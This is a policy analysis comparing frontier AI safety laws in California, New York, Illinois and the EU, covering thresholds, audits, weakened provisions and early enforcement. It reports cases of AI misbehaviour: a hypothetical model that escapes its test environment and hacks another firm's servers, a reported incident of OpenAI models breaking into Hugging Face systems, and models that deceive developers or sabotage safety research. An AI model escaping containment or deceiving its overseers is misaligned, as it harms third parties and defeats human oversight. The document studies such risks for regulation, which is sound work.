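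The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the duties to publish a framework and have it audited start a year later. The later date applies only to those two duties, so developers will apparently have to register, report incidents and publish transparency reports from 2027. A company that becomes a large frontier developer after the start of 2028 has 90 days before its audit duty begins.

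The auditor checks whether the company has substantially complied with the act's section on frameworks, which also covers transparency reports, internal-use summaries, redactions and misleading statements. The audit is limited to this section, as the law firm DLA Piper (2026) says, so the auditor need not examine whether the company reported its incidents on time or punished a whistleblower. Levi and colleagues describe the audit too broadly, as covering the act's obligations generally.

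The company must follow its own framework, so the auditor must check whether it did what it promised. For Heron, this could mean checking that the company ran the tests it had described, that the results reached the executives who were supposed to see them, and that the safeguards were in place on 4 October 2027. The auditor must also assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether it has given senior staff real authority to carry out the framework. The lead auditor signs the report, which must explain any material deviation from the framework, recommend improvements and describe the audit's method.

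The act requires auditors to have demonstrated competence, including experience of employing or contracting people with technical expertise in the safety of frontier models, but the state has no list of approved auditors. An accounting firm could qualify by hiring such people, and a specialist testing organization could qualify if it can also perform an audit. Neither the company nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other. The company can pay for the work, but not on terms that depend on the result.

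These rules exclude the most obvious conflicts of interest, but the developer still chooses the auditor and can choose another next year, so a firm that wants to keep a client has a reason to be lenient. The act also requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", a term from financial accounting, where such standards are long established. AI safety has far fewer established standards, so the first few audit reports may strongly influence how the term is interpreted.

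Auditors must have access to all material reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the company has published. The company can require them to read this material on its premises and forbid them to copy it or take notes. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state. Rewind 93.5, a local radio station, reports that legislators clarified the auditors' qualifications, the content of the audit and the protection of confidential material after hearing from Senate Republicans, Anthropic, the advocacy group Secure AI and the state's emergency agency.

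A company that skips the audit faces the same penalties as in New York, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. However, the act sets no deadline for auditors to finish, so the public may not see a report until late 2028 or later.

### Rules that companies write for themselves

All three states require a company to have safety rules but let the company decide what those rules are. According to the committee analysis of SB 53, the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards". Once a company publishes its safety framework, however, the state can enforce it.

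Suppose the company behind Heron has promised in its safety framework not to release any model that gives substantial help with pathogens until outside experts confirm that its safeguards work. Heron gives such help, but with a competitor about to release a similar model, the company releases it without that confirmation. The release violates SB 53, and from January 2027 it would also violate the RAISE Act. Before 2026, the company would only have broken a voluntary promise. If it had committed only to having executives "take test results into account", the same release might not have violated either law.

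The EU code also lets companies set their own risk tiers, but it attaches more conditions, such as the use of independent evaluators. The law firm Latham & Watkins notes that California and New York only require large developers to describe how they use third parties. None of the state laws expressly gives officials the power to keep a dangerous model off the market.

### The case for disclosure

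Legislators had practical reasons to regulate this way. The companies know far more about their models than any state agency does, and testing methods change quickly. A statute that prescribed particular tests in 2025 might have required obsolete ones by 2027, whereas companies can revise a framework within weeks.

The expert group that Newsom convened after vetoing SB 1047 compared AI developers with tobacco companies, which knew that smoking caused cancer and concealed it. The group thought that requiring developers to disclose internal risk assessments makes such concealment harder and gives policymakers evidence for stricter rules, if those prove necessary. The comparison supports making companies disclose what they already know, but it is less helpful for risks they haven't looked for.

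Anthropic supported the bill with a different argument, about competition. It wrote to the committee that SB 53 would formalize what it and several other laboratories already did. Without a law, it argued, developers of increasingly powerful models could face growing incentives to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes to compete. A common duty removes some of that pressure, because a company that publishes its risk assessments knows that its rivals must publish theirs too. Anthropic had an interest in this outcome, since the law would require little new of it and would bind its competitors, but its argument fits the legislature's finding that not all developers were reporting consistently.

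Similar laws in several large states may also have effects beyond those states, because a developer will rarely write a separate framework for each one. DLA Piper sees the three laws as an emerging de facto national standard for transparency.

### The objection that companies can write weak rules

None of the three statutes sets a minimum level of safety. A company has to describe its thresholds and safeguards, but it can set the thresholds so high that no model will reach them for years, and a sentence or two about safeguards might be enough. The penalties may even encourage companies to make vague promises, since precise ones are easier to break.

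A company can also lower its own standards. It must publish the revised framework and a justification within 30 days of making a material change, but no official has to approve the justification. The company could weaken its framework on 1 October, release Heron under the new version three days later, and publish that version at the end of the month. It would still have to summarize its risk assessments on release day without misleading anyone, which limits how much it could hide.

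*Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), a paper from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, criticizes the law by quoting the California experts' own report, which says that "transparency alone is insufficient". The experts had also stressed independent evaluation. An earlier version of SB 53 would have required independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed this requirement to reduce opposition. They also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. For a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue, $1 million is 0.005% of that revenue, while the EU's AI Act allows fines of up to 3%.

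The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations objected that a $1 million penalty was excessive for what might be a paperwork error, and asked for at least 60 days to correct mistakes before any penalty. They also considered quarterly summaries unnecessary and warned that hackers or foreign governments might steal them. The worry about theft is reasonable, since an office that collects every leading developer's risk assessments is an attractive target. The complaint about penalties is less convincing, given the size of these companies and especially because the amount must depend on the severity of the violation.

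The Illinois audit partly addresses the objection that the rules are weak, because it makes it harder for a company to publish a demanding framework and quietly ignore it. But the auditor measures the company against its own framework, so a company with an undemanding one could receive an excellent report. The auditor must make recommendations about how to comply with the section, but not about how much risk to accept.

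The remaining pressure comes from outside the statutes. Researchers and journalists can compare frameworks and embarrass a company whose rules are weaker than its rivals'. A company that has signed the EU code has to defend its risk tiers to the AI Office and would find it awkward to publish looser ones in California. Neither pressure is a legal duty under state law, and a developer that cares little about its reputation and stays out of the European market could escape both.

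### Duties, deadlines and penalties in the three states

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 1 January 2028 |
| Published framework (large developers) | Yearly review; changes published within 30 days | Same, with subjects described "in detail" | Same as California |
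| Transparency report | By the day of release | By the day of release | By the day of release, with machine-readable summaries |
| Summaries of risk from internal use (large developers) | Every three months, or on the developer's own reasonable schedule, to the Office of Emergency Services | Every three months, or on a schedule DIGIT accepts, to DIGIT | Every three months, or on a schedule the emergency management agency accepts, to that agency |
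| Report of a critical safety incident | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from determination or reasonable belief | 72 hours from reasonable belief |
| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours, to a suitable authority | 24 hours, to a suitable authority | 24 hours, to a suitable authority |
| Independent audit (large developers) | None | None | Every year |
| Registration (large developers) | None | Every two years | Every year |
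| Whistleblower protection in the act | Yes, with a right to sue | None | Yes |
| Enforcer | Attorney General; employees in retaliation cases | Attorney General; DIGIT for registration and fees | Attorney General; emergency management agency for registration and fees |
| Maximum penalty (large developers) | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one; $1,000 a day for failing to register | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one; $1,000 a day for failing to register |

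## Whether a weakened rule has survived

Legislators in both California and New York voted to ban the release of dangerous models, but neither state has such a ban today. In Europe, the experts who drafted the Code of Practice shortened its safety chapter before publication, and in 2026 the EU postponed part of the AI Act. All these rules lost content, so whether they survived depends on how much a rule can lose and still count as the same rule.

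### A test for lost content

Rules make the most difference to developers that would rather not comply, since a careful developer will test its models even without a statute. A reasonable way to judge a weakened rule is therefore to ask which of its duties would bind an unwilling developer.

Suppose investors buy Heron's developer and want to release models as fast as the law allows, so they do only what it requires. A duty binds them if they can't weaken it by writing vague documents or avoid it by refusing to sign a code, and if someone outside the company can discover and punish a breach. If an amended law contains no such duty, the law has survived in name only. If it contains a few, the law has survived in part, and the next question is what those duties protect against.

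This test is slightly too harsh. A duty that binds only willing companies can still stop them from cutting corners when a competitor does, as Anthropic argued in support of SB 53. The comparisons also have different starting points. SB 1047 never became law, so comparing it with SB 53 shows how far legislators lowered their aims. The RAISE Act and the AI Act were already law when legislators amended them.

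### SB 1047 and SB 53

SB 1047 would have regulated developers before they began to train a model. According to AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), a copy of the bill, a developer would have needed the ability to shut down the model and every copy under its control, and a safety protocol specific enough for an outsider to check. It would also have had to take reasonable care to prevent "critical harm", such as mass casualties or $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. If an unreasonable risk of such harm remained, the developer could not have released the model or used it internally.

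These duties would have bound Heron's new owners. A vague protocol would have been a poor defence, because a court could have considered whether it was worse than those of developers with similarly powerful models. From 2026, an independent auditor would have checked compliance every year, and a senior officer would have had to sign an annual statement. The Attorney General could have sought damages or a court order. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could have reached 10% of the cost of the computation used to train the model, and 30% for later violations. If that computation cost $300 million, the maximum penalty would have been $30 million for the first violation and $90 million for each later one.

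SB 53 contains no release ban, shutdown requirement or audit, and its maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. Heron's owners could write an undemanding framework and comply with it easily. Their other duties, such as reporting incidents, all concern information. SB 53 would help the public and the state learn what the owners are doing, but it would seldom stop them.

Legislators also weakened SB 53 shortly before passing it. The California Legislature's *Senate Third Reading SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) lists thirteen recent amendments. One limited several kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm, and another removed the Attorney General's power to adjust which developers the law covers. It is hard to establish who asked for each change. San Francisco Public Press (2026) requested the correspondence between industry and the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, but he did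 not respond and legislative officials declined to release it.

Much of the technology industry had opposed SB 1047 (Los Angeles Times, *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley*, 2024). Newsom gave different reasons for rejecting it in his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024). He argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting. But he agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and that developers must adopt safety protocols.

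SB 53 does not meet Governor Newsom's main objection to SB 1047. It too applies only to models trained with enormous amounts of computation, and it reserves most duties for companies with high revenue. The two bills differ most clearly in the burden they place on developers. When Wiener presented the new version in July 2025, he ended one message with "No liability", according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* (2025).

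Newsom had also asked for a law based on evidence, and the expert group he convened after vetoing SB 1047 gave legislators a basis for one. One of the group's three leaders, the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, had lobbied against SB 1047, but MultiState still found the principles in the group's draft report surprisingly close to those of the vetoed bill. Anthropic defended SB 53 for relying on disclosure instead of the previous year's "prescriptive technical mandates". Supporters of SB 53 can also point out that it is in force, unlike SB 1047.

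### The RAISE Act before and after the bargain

New York provides better evidence of lost content, because the stronger text became law. Hochul signed it on 19 December 2025, and it was due to take effect 90 days later, on 19 March 2026. On 27 March she signed the amendment that replaced it, so the original act was apparently in force for eight days.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) is the original text, which the legislature passed in June 2025. It prohibited large developers from deploying a frontier model if this "would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. Deployment included a company's own use of the model, except for training, testing or legal compliance. Developers also had to put appropriate safeguards in place and record their tests in enough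 detail for outsiders to repeat them. The Attorney General could ask a court to stop a violation, or seek up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for each later one.

The amended text, the New York State Senate's *An act to amend the general business law, in relation to transparency* (2026), omits the ban and the independent duty to install safeguards. It cuts the maximum penalties by 90% and no longer provides for court orders. It also defines large developers by annual revenue instead of training spending, so a company with a powerful model but low revenue is exempt from most duties.

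The bill that New York State Senate members introduced in March 2025 required an annual independent audit and protected whistleblowers, including contractors. Legislators dropped both provisions before they voted in June, so the governor's later bargain did not remove the audit.

The amendment also changed which incidents companies must report. Under the June text, they had to report the theft of a model's parameters within 72 hours if it demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, even if nobody had been hurt. Now they must report theft only if it leads to death or injury. A spokesman for Andrew Gounardes, the bill's Senate sponsor, told San Francisco Public Press that the original wording was meant to close a loophole in California's law. The newspaper describes the new rule as requiring reports only after harm, which is largely right, although a model that deceives its developer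 can still trigger a report before anyone is hurt.

Hochul's first proposal went even further. She wanted to replace the bill's whole text with California's, with minimal changes, Lapowsky reported in *New York’s governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act*. AI companies had been urging her to follow SB 53 more closely, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025). Gounardes said he felt heavy pressure from venture capitalists during the negotiations. But two people who had seen Hochul's draft told Lapowsky that it went beyond what even Tech:NYC, the local industry group, had sought.

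The governor's stated objection was that the June bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). "Unreasonable risk" is a vague standard, although courts apply similar ones in ordinary negligence cases. Legislators could have defined the term or let an agency define it, but they removed the duty, which suggests that vagueness was not the only problem.

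Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025) reported that Hochul also said matching California created a "unified benchmark" among leading technology states. Tech:NYC (2025) welcomed the amendment as a step away from "patchwork policy". Common definitions and document formats save companies work, but consistency is no reason to prefer the weaker of two laws. A company could have complied with New York's release ban without writing a second framework for California. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* calls the core transparency requirements "largely intact". That is a fair description of those requirements, but the firm's list of the amendment's three changes omits the loss of the ban.

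The sponsors won some concessions. City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) reports that they restored the 72-hour deadline, which Hochul had wanted to extend to 15 days, and gained a new oversight office with broader authority than California's. Alex Bores, the Assembly sponsor, argued that this proved SB 53 was "not the ceiling on AI safety". Gounardes said he would try again to recover what they had lost.

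The June text would have been much stricter on Heron's new owners than the amended act. The amended act adds a few duties, such as registration and quarterly summaries on internal use, and the new office can extend the reporting duties. The act has survived as a disclosure law with a supervisor, but it no longer directly limits dangerous releases.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE Act, June 2025 | RAISE Act, amended |
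|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on release at unreasonable risk | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Limits on risky internal use | Yes | Only what the developer's framework promises | Yes | Only what the developer's framework promises |
| Independent audit | Every year from 2026 | None | None | None |
| Report of stolen parameters | If risk demonstrably rises | If death or injury follows | If risk demonstrably rises | If death or injury follows |
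| Maximum penalty for a first violation | 10% of the cost of training computation | $1 million | $10 million | $1 million |
| Maximum penalty for a later violation | 30% of that cost | $1 million | $30 million | $3 million |

### The EU code's third draft and final text

The EU code lost less between its third draft, of 11 March 2025, and its publication on 10 July. The drafters reduced sixteen safety and security commitments to ten, mostly by merging them. The final code kept independent external evaluation and the duty to decide before release whether risks are acceptable.

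The clearest loss is in whistleblower protection. The March draft included a separate commitment not to retaliate against workers who gave the AI Office information about systemic risks. The final chapter lists such a policy only as an example of a healthy risk culture. EU whistleblower law partly fills this gap, because since August 2026 it has protected people who report infringements of the AI Act. The European Commission has also opened a secure channel for such reports.

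The final text is stricter than the March draft about risks to fundamental rights and to society as a whole. The draft listed these risks only for "potential consideration", but signatories now have to look for them. Members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the AI Act had protested against making this optional. But Meta called the emerging code unworkable, and the US government wrote to the Commission in April 2025 to oppose it. Supporters of a shorter code argued that companies had to be able to follow it and willing to sign it.

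Heron's reluctant owners could refuse to sign either version of the code. They would still have the four duties in Article 55 of the AI Act, which are the core of the EU's rule and which the code's drafters had no power to change. A weaker code could still help the owners indirectly, since officials are likely to judge companies that haven't signed it by its standards.

### The AI Omnibus and the liability proposal

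In July 2025, the heads of more than forty European companies, including Airbus and ASML, asked the EU to pause the AI Act's rules on high-risk systems and general-purpose models for two years. The Commission first refused any pause, then in November proposed delaying the high-risk rules, arguing that the technical standards companies needed were not ready. Digital rights groups opposed the wider package of changes as a rollback of existing protections.

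The resulting law, the AI Omnibus, postponed the rules for most high-risk uses from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For high-risk AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, it moved the date from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. But the European Commission announced that enforcement for general-purpose models, including those that carry systemic risk, had begun on schedule.

Companies do not have to follow the high-risk rules until the new dates arrive. Postponement is still better for the rules' supporters than repeal, because the duties will begin automatically unless legislators vote for another delay. But the first delay could make a second one easier to request, especially if the standards are late again.

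The Commission also abandoned its proposed AI Liability Directive. The 2022 proposal would have made it easier for people harmed by AI to sue. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presumed that a company's fault had caused the harm. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. It was trying to cut regulation and improve European competitiveness at the time. Axel Voss, the European Parliament's lead negotiator, criticized the decision.

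The directive never became law, so its withdrawal removed no existing duty. The withdrawal is still good evidence that the EU was becoming more reluctant to burden AI companies months before the Omnibus. Liability can also bind unwilling companies, because injured people can enforce it when regulators do nothing. Some of that pressure remains because a revised EU directive on defective products covers software, and member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law.

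### Duties that legislators have added

Other recent laws have moved towards outside scrutiny, according to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026). In September 2026, California passed SB 813, which lets the state officially recognize organizations that evaluate AI systems. A companion bill, AB 1405, requires AI auditors to register by 2029. Connecticut has launched a pilot programme with up to five such organizations. SB 813 would not bind Heron's owners, however, because it does not require any developer to obtain an evaluation.

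Illinois enacted an audit requirement in July 2026 that would bind developers from 2028. Similar proposals had failed three times. SB 1047 and the first RAISE bill contained audit clauses with nearly identical wording, and an early version of SB 53 also had an audit duty. The Illinois audit is weaker than the one SB 1047 would have required, because the auditor will mainly check whether a developer has kept its own promises, not whether it has met a legal duty of reasonable care.

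## Which models and companies the rules cover

The EU's rules apply to more developers than the state laws do, because the EU's computation threshold is ten times lower and it has no revenue test. Heron's developer is assumed to meet every threshold, but many models would fall under one set of rules and not another. It is disputed whether the EU's rules apply to models that a company never releases.

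| | EU AI Act | California, New York and Illinois |
|---|---|---|
| Computation | Presumption of systemic risk above 10²⁵ FLOP | Frontier model above 10²⁶ operations |
| Way to cover a model below the threshold | The Commission designates it | In California, only a new statute |
| Revenue | No threshold | More than $500 million a year for most duties |
| Event that brings a company under the law | Placing a model on the EU market | Training a frontier model, or starting to |
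| Link to territory | Supply in the EU, wherever the company is based | The state's jurisdiction over the company |

### The EU's presumption and the power to designate

The AI Act's lighter duties, on documentation and copyright, apply to all general-purpose models. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) normally treat a model as general-purpose if its training used more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. A model that can only transcribe speech does not count, however much computation its training used.

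The safety duties apply only to models with systemic risk. The main legal test is whether a model's capabilities "match or exceed" those of the most advanced models. A model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to meet this test, but the company may try to rebut the presumption when it notifies the Commission. It must supply evidence, such as benchmark results, and carry out the safety duties while officials consider its case. It cannot argue that its safeguards make the model safe, because the Commission regards safeguards as a way to manage systemic risk and not as proof that there is none.

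The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. This partly solves the problem of efficient training methods, since officials can cover a highly capable model trained with only 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, but they must first find out how capable it is. The developer of a designated model must wait six months before asking for a reassessment.

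### How fine-tuning counts

Both the EU and California count more than the computation used in the initial training run. California includes computation used for any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer, according to AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025). If a company trains a model with 9 × 10²⁵ operations and then fine-tunes it with another 2 × 10²⁵, the total is 1.1 × 10²⁶ and the model becomes a frontier model under California's law.

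The EU also counts the computation a company uses to generate private training data. A company that generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 must count the computation for all 100. Companies can leave out safety tests, failed experiments, and the training of a "parent" model in distillation, where a smaller model learns from a larger one's output. A distilled model with a total of 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP would therefore stay below the threshold even if its parent took 2 × 10²⁶, and the rules tied to the threshold would apply only if the Commission designated the model. Companies' estimates may be off by up to 30%, so a model reported at 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP could be slightly above the threshold.

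The European Commission normally treats a company that modifies another company's model as the provider of a new model only if the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. If the original took 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, the modification would have to use more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Most businesses that adapt a model for their customers use far less.

California defines a frontier developer as a person who has used, or intends to use, enough computation to train a frontier model. A business that spends 10²⁴ operations adapting someone else's frontier model probably does not qualify. The wording is somewhat ambiguous, because the computation counted includes "the original training run" and the law does not specify who must have carried it out.

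### Placing a model on the market

"Placing on the market" means making a model available in the EU for the first time in the course of a commercial activity, even if the model is free. The company can offer it through a chatbot, mobile app, cloud service or download, or let customers connect their software to it. The Commission also counts internal use when a company relies on the model for processes that are essential to a product or service for others, or that affect people's rights in the EU.

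The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) confirms that the EU rules apply wherever a company is based. A company outside the EU must normally appoint a representative in the EU before it offers a model there. If a developer supplies its model only to a customer outside the EU, and that customer builds it into a product sold in the EU, the developer is still the model's provider unless it has clearly ruled out use in the EU.

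SB 53's definitions set no geographic limit, so in practice the law's reach depends on whether California has jurisdiction over the developer. New York's registration duty, by contrast, depends on activity in the state.

### Two companies with modest revenue

Suppose a company with $300 million in annual revenue trains a model with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP and releases it in both the EU and the United States. The model is at three times the EU threshold, so the company has all the duties for systemic risk and faces a maximum fine of €15 million. None of the three state laws applies, because the model is well below their threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP.

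This company has a reasonable chance of rebutting the EU's presumption. The Commission considers how far a model exceeds the threshold, and the level of capability it treats as "most advanced" can change. If the leading models are trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP may no longer be among the most advanced. But the company would need evidence of what its model can do, and a good result on a standard benchmark could weaken its case.

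A second company has $200 million in revenue and releases a model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That is twenty times the EU's threshold, so the company probably could not rebut the presumption. It is also a frontier developer under the state laws, but not a large one. In California it has only the lighter duties and cannot be fined for neglecting them.

The revenue test therefore exempts a company from most state duties even if its model is as dangerous as a larger rival's. This can happen in practice because investors can pay for a very expensive training run before a company earns much. California narrows the gap by counting the revenue of affiliates, so if the second company has a parent that earns $400 million, the total of $600 million makes it a large developer. It also narrows the gap by using revenue from the previous calendar year, so a fast-growing company takes on the heavier duties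 the year after it passes $500 million.

### An unreleased model that causes harm during testing

Suppose a company with $20 billion in revenue trains a model with 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP and keeps it in-house. During a test of its hacking ability, the model escapes the test environment, breaks into another firm's servers in Germany and does €3 million in damage, but nobody is hurt. Something similar happened in July 2026, when OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) quotes OpenAI's finding that an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role in the incident.

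The argument that the AI Act does not apply relies on three of its provisions. A company becomes the provider of a model by placing it on the market, which this company has not done. The definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Article 2(8) also excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, and a hacking test in a laboratory is plainly testing. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that lawyers consider testing out of reach for this reason. Huxiu's *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary on unreleased models, also describes a structural gap. It adds that the Commission could designate such a model as carrying systemic risk, but this would not settle whether the duties apply before release.

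The Commission interprets the Act more broadly. Under its guidelines, a model's lifecycle begins with the main pre-training run, the large initial stage of training that gives a model its general abilities. Anything the same company later builds from that run counts as the same model, and the company must assess and reduce systemic risks throughout the lifecycle. Lexis+, a legal research service, notes that the Commission also recognizes in a question-and-answer paper that some duties relate to the development stage. After the summer's incidents, the AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models, which suggests it considers the subject within its powers.

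How well this reading works depends on the model's history. If the escaped model is a research version built from the same pre-training run as a product already on sale in Europe, the guidelines treat the two as one model, so the Commission has a strong case. It also has a fairly good case if the company was preparing the model for release, because the Act requires notification before training ends and the duty to manage risk covers the model's whole life. But the company could then cancel the release and argue that it never became a provider.

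The hardest case for the Commission is a model from a separate training run that the company never meant to release. Recital 97 of the EU AI Act supports both sides. It says that models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations", but the next sentence repeats the exclusion for models used solely for research before release. Recitals are part of the Act's explanatory preamble, and courts can use them to interpret its articles but not to override them.

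In *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, Pistillo (2025) of the AI evaluation organization Apollo Research offers another way to cover such models. The argument starts from the Act's rules on AI systems, meaning models combined with the software and tools that let them act. A company can put a system "into service" for its own use in the EU. When it builds its own model into such a system, Recital 97 treats the model as placed on the market. An unreleased model that writes software for the company's staff in Dublin could therefore be covered.

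The Act also exempts models and systems made and used solely for scientific research. Pistillo reads this narrowly, by analogy with the EU's chemicals law, which separates small laboratory experiments from research aimed at a product. Under this reading, a small model built to study deception would be exempt, but one that helps the company train its next product would not. Pistillo concedes that the distinction is hard to draw, since some scientific research is done on an enormous scale and a discovery about how models learn may later improve a product.

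This argument is more persuasive for everyday internal use than for the model in our example. A company that is still testing a model has arguably not put it into service, and Pistillo accepts that work before any deployment is probably exempt. If the company ran the test in California, it would also be hard to call this its "own use in the Union", even though the damage was in Germany. Pistillo's best argument is that if the Act excluded internal general-purpose models and the systems built on them, it would still cover internal systems based on weaker, specialized models. That would be odd for a law concerned with risk, but the legislators may have written it badly.

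The Code of Practice clearly applies to work before release, but it does not settle the dispute over models that are never released. Signatories commit to assessing risks during development and to continuing development only if they find those risks acceptable. The code also lists a model's ability to automate AI research as a source of systemic risk. As Pistillo points out, however, the duties that apply to a covered model before release are a separate issue from whether the Act covers a model that will never be released. The code is a way to comply with the Act, so it cannot extend the Act to models the Act does not already cover. Only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question, since the Commission's guidelines are not binding.

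California's law avoids this dispute because a company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training a frontier model. The company in our example therefore needs a safety framework and must give the state its summaries on internal use. If it promised in that framework to run hacking tests on an isolated network and didn't, it broke the law. It does not have to produce a transparency report, since that duty depends on deployment, which California defines as making a model available to a third party for purposes other than developing or evaluating it.

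However, the company might not have to report the break-in to California, because nobody was hurt and the damage was far below $1 billion. It would have to report the incident if the model had deceived it in a way that showed materially increased catastrophic risk. The exception for tests meant to provoke deception would not apply, because the company designed this test to measure hacking ability. In the EU, a signatory to the code would probably have to report the break-in within 5 or 15 days, depending on how officials classify the harm, but only if the Act covers the model.

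### A Chinese open-weight model in Europe

Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model. If a Chinese company trains such a model with 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP and, as part of its business, uploads it to a public repository that Europeans use, it has placed the model on the EU market, even though the download is free. The company, not the repository, is the model's provider.

The Act exempts the makers of some open-source models from documentation duties and from appointing a representative in the EU, but not if the model has systemic risk. The Chinese company therefore has the same safety duties as an American one. If its model had taken only 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, the company could use the exemption, provided the licence is truly free. A licence that forbids commercial use, or requires a separate agreement above a certain number of users, does not qualify. The company would still need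 a copyright policy and a public summary of its training data.

The company could avoid these duties by clearly excluding the EU from its licence. A European business that nevertheless built the model into a product would become the provider and have to assess the systemic risks of a model it had not trained. This rule protects the EU's market in principle, but few such businesses could carry out that assessment.

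Enforcement would also be difficult if the company had no staff or assets in Europe. The Commission could order it to withdraw the model, but people who had already downloaded the parameters would keep them. Even so, the EU is asserting authority over Chinese developers. Constantin reports that the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said the AI Office had sent its first requests for information to leading providers around the world, without naming them. Huxiu advises Chinese companies to build compliance into training and testing now instead of waiting for regulators to act.

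The state laws would not apply to this model, because it was trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. A Chinese developer that trained a model above that threshold would fit the wording of SB 53, but California would have to establish jurisdiction over the company in court, which would be harder if it had no office or customers in the state.

### How many developers the rules reach

Estimates of the number of developers are rough. Secure Privacy, a company that sells compliance software, puts the number of providers above 10²⁵ FLOP at 5 to 15 worldwide, but gives no source. Huxiu reports that more than 30 providers received the AI Office's first requests. The two figures are compatible because the requests went to providers of general-purpose models, not only those above 10²⁵ FLOP. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that providers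 whose models carry systemic risk received additional questions.

The state laws' threshold of 10²⁶ operations is higher than the EU's 10²⁵, so any model above the state threshold is also above the EU's. If Secure Privacy's estimate is right, the state laws can apply to at most 15 developers, and probably to fewer than ten large ones. These numbers may grow because the thresholds are fixed and developers are using more computation.

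The rules cover few companies because legislators set the thresholds high to single out those with the most capable models. A regulator can examine ten companies far more closely than a thousand, but each gap in coverage matters more when so few are covered. If one of ten large developers kept its best model in-house and the EU's rules did not apply to that model, the AI Office would lose oversight of what might be the most dangerous model in the world. The thresholds also leave out risks from smaller models. In SB 53 itself, California's legislators acknowledged that models from smaller companies may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and need further legislation.

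## What regulators and prosecutors have done with the rules

California's Attorney General has been able to enforce SB 53 since 1 January 2026, and the EU's AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. Officials usually begin with a request for information, which the company must answer but which is not an accusation. In a formal proceeding, they allege a breach and the company can defend itself. A penalty, or a final order to change the company's conduct, normally comes only at the end of such a proceeding.

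By early December 2026, the two authorities had got this far:

| Step | European Union | California |
|---|---|---|
| Power to enforce | Since 2 August 2026 | Since 1 January 2026 |
| Request for information | August 2026, to more than 30 providers; autumn 2026, to OpenAI and Anthropic about particular incidents | End of September 2026, a subpoena to OpenAI |
| Formal proceeding | None reported | Lawsuit against OpenAI on 16 November 2026, under older laws |
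| Penalty or final order | None reported | None reported |

### The allegation about GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026, five weeks after SB 53 took effect, the Midas Project, a watchdog group outside government, accused OpenAI of violating the law by releasing the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards required by OpenAI's own safety framework. Nolan (2026) reports both sides in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*. OpenAI had rated the model a "high" cybersecurity risk, the first of its models to reach that level. The framework requires special safeguards to prevent such models from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities.

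OpenAI denied this and said it was "confident in our compliance". It interprets the framework as requiring the extra safeguards only when a model combines high cybersecurity risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work alone for extended periods. It said that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy. But OpenAI also conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous", and it explained its interpretation in the safety report published with the model, just when the rule might have delayed the release. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, replied that the wording didn't look ambiguous to him.

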